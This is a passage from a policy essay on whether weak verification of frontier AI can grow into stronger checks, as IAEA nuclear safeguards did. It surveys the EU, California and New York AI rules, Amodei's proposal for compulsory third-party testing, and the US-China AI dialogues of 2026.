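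The agency then strengthened its checks on other countries, partly under existing agreements. In 1992 its board confirmed that it could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, and inspectors later began wiping surfaces to look for traces of nuclear material. Further checks required each country's consent. The Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, requires a country to report far more of its nuclear activity and lets inspectors visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. The country may cover equipment to protect commercial secrets. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force.

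The growth of the IAEA's safeguards is the best nuclear evidence for starting small, because the weak early system gave the agency the staff, legal powers and working relationships to build on. But safeguards have achieved least in the countries under most suspicion. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 and later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran applied the Additional Protocol twice without ratifying it, and stopped both times.

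Other weak agreements have stayed weak. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has never had an inspection system, even though Russia's president admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken it with a huge secret programme. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001. Daley partly blames disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. These disputes were harder to settle because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

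### Where the comparison breaks down

Panda separates two kinds of nuclear verification that AI researchers often conflate. The IAEA inspects countries to confirm that their civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, much as a regulator or international body might check civilian data centres. Arms control lets rivals confirm that they are both keeping an agreement, as the United States and China might by checking each other's most advanced AI projects. Success with the first kind is weak evidence that the second will work.

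The IAEA example is less encouraging for AI than the number of participating countries suggests. The Additional Protocol spread mostly among countries without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have to accept much less inspection. AI verification would have to start with the leaders in AI, since they own most of the chips and build the most dangerous models.

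Daley also doubts that rivals in AI have the same reason to hold back as nuclear rivals did. Some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. A country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has no such reason, and even giving advance warning of its plans would put it at some disadvantage. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that governments built the bomb, while private companies are building AI, and predicts that no single event will focus attention as the first nuclear explosion did.

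Deeper checks can also make agreement harder. In Daley's account, a state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. This leaves more doubt about its compliance, which opponents at home use to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI speeds up the cycle because better analysis can extract more secrets from the same records, including records collected years earlier.

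These objections weaken the nuclear analogy but don't defeat it. Large AI data centres are easier to see than fermenters, and their chips are easier to count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a review of three types of agreement, concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems of AI verification to a level that nuclear inspectors managed successfully. It recommends that privacy-preserving hardware checks be developed in advance, and that the first system have the authority to close its own gaps when governments are ready.

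### From promises to law

AI companies have gone through the same process faster. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that independent experts would help test their models before release. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. California then made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. A practice that some companies had adopted voluntarily became a legal duty within about two years, which is evidence for starting with weak checks.

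American federal requirements grew weaker instead. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Because this duty rested on an executive order, the next president could revoke it, and President Trump did so in January 2025. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

The table shows the main rules in early December 2026.

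| Rule | Status | What it asks of developers | Must outsiders test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties began in August 2025; the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce severe risks, protect the models and report serious incidents | Not automatically, but the Commission can carry out its own evaluation |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | No, but developers must say how far they used outside evaluators |
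| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to start in January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In progress | Offer the government up to 30 days' access before release | No; taking part is voluntary |

The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further than the Act by calling for outside evaluators for most of the riskiest models. It allows exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

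California's law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, protects employees who report dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. But developers write their own frameworks and can weaken them, as long as they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. A company could comply fully with a poor framework. An earlier draft of the law also required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

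The Commission's power to evaluate a model is more like the IAEA's special inspections. If a company's documents are not enough, officials can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. They need no new law to do so. This power can still weaken if officials are reluctant to use it, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been with their right to demand an inspection.

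Deep access to AI companies and authority over them have so far developed separately. METR has deep access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic permits it. California can fine a company that lies about its risks, but has no inspectors inside the company to discover the lie. A check needs both access and authority to grow into one that a rival or a sceptical public could rely on.

### Amodei's case for compulsory tests

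In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that transparency laws were right for their time but are no longer enough. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, people could foresee that AI might become dangerous but not exactly how, so detailed rules might have produced useless paperwork and missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California and New York, and later SB 315 in Illinois, expecting that evidence from company disclosures would help legislators write more precise rules.

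He thinks that time has come. For every model above a set amount of computing, his proposal would require a qualified third party to test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The testers might work for a public agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights and report incidents promptly.

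Amodei points to Claude Mythos Preview as the reason he changed his mind, because its hacking ability showed that such models had become matters of national security. He does not say that the disclosures required by law changed his mind, although the shift looks like the staged approach working as intended. He estimates that the measures governments were starting to take were at least a year behind the technology.

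Making the tests compulsory would mainly stop companies from refusing them. The proposal would not make the tests more thorough, and that June it was already hard to find the limits of the strongest models with the best tests available. The proposal also focuses on release, although a model can do damage inside the company before anyone outside uses it. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to comply, but a costly test might burden it less than a smaller competitor. Legislators therefore have reason to examine the details closely, though his argument doesn't depend on his motives.

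The United States would also have to decide who runs the tests. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience of testing leading models, but it is not a regulator, and its agreements with companies are voluntary. The Commerce Department, by contrast, had the power under export law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations for the time being. A testing law would achieve little if the only people able to run the tests were not independent of the White House.

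### Washington and Beijing

AI talks between the United States and China have already lapsed once, after the American administration changed. Officials had met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society blames the lapse mainly on staffing, because the diplomats and White House officials involved had no institution behind them with both technical skill and authority over AI models.

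The talks revived when President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement. The Next Web reported that the meeting had produced no schedule, working group or signed text on AI.

Their September summit in Washington went further. This time both governments announced the dialogue, with a meeting due by November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents (for the Chinese announcement, see Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthrough, but that analysts valued the working groups it created.

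*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that before the third summit, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

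Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent's account of this, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contains two different promises. The first is that humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The second is that a human must be involved before any major military operation. An automatic gun that fires at a single drone might break the first promise but keep the second, so a verifier would need to know which one applied. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

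The subject is also one of the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues are hopeful about verifying AI in data centres but expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. The measures announced in 2026 may lead to verification, but none of them lets either country check anything, so we cannot yet tell from them whether weak verification between these rivals would grow stronger.

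Asia Society expects it to take at least one or two years of work to reach a layered arrangement of technical exchanges, political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures. It suggests that misuse of AI for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons may be the easiest place to start, because neither country wants others to gain such knowledge. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for this danger since April 2024. Cyberattacks also worry both governments, but each would be reluctant to discuss its own methods.

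Researchers have got further than the negotiators. On 24 November twelve Chinese and Western authors published Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint study of how the two countries might turn broad aims into claims that each could check. It discusses three approaches that could work together:

- oversight-based verification;
- proof-based verification;
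- infrastructure-based verification.

These appear to correspond to checks by auditors and inspectors, cryptographic and mathematical evidence, and monitoring of chips and data centres. Using them together would make sense, because an auditor can judge a company's conduct, which a device on a cable cannot, and the device can count computing that the company hides from the auditor. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing, and that officials and companies still need to work out arrangements both countries could accept.

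Such methods have attracted interest in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls for outside tests that others can repeat and for records that reveal tampering. The field there is still very small, though, and a joint paper by academics does not commit either government to anything.

### Shocks, trials and political openings

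The nuclear cases suggest that weak checks seldom lead to stronger ones on their own. Iraq's secret nuclear programme gave governments a reason to strengthen the IAEA, and Gorbachev's change of policy opened Soviet missile bases to inspection. A shock was not enough to bring stronger checks on biological weapons, because governments had neither an inspection system to extend nor a method that industry would tolerate. Five or so well-known cases are too few to prove a rule, but they fit the advice in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* to prepare methods and legal powers before the political opportunity arrives.

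By that standard, the most useful early checks give the verifier a right it can use more fully later. The EU's power to evaluate models does this. A voluntary audit does it less well because the company can end it, though auditors learn how to do the work. A certificate that companies obtain by filling in the same forms every year could do harm, because it would satisfy public demand for checks without preparing anyone for a harder test.

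Joint trials have the best record of making deeper checks acceptable. The 1988 experiment is one example. Another is the work of an international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has never entered into force, but its monitoring stations are operating and have detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests.

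AI developers and governments do not have two decades to strengthen weak checks. Even the six years that the IAEA took to get from the discovery in Iraq to the Additional Protocol could be too long. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run that needed 9,000 chips at the time of a similar discovery would need about 12 by the time inspectors got new powers six years later.

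Daley therefore wants short rounds of testing in which agencies, companies and independent scientists measure what each method detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Speed matters because a warning can't prevent anything once someone has trained and copied a model. The two countries could run the first rounds separately or unofficially, before they agree on a treaty. The scientists who took seismometers to Kazakhstan in 1986 did much the same, but they needed permission from a Soviet government that had already stopped its own nuclear tests and wanted the Americans to stop theirs.
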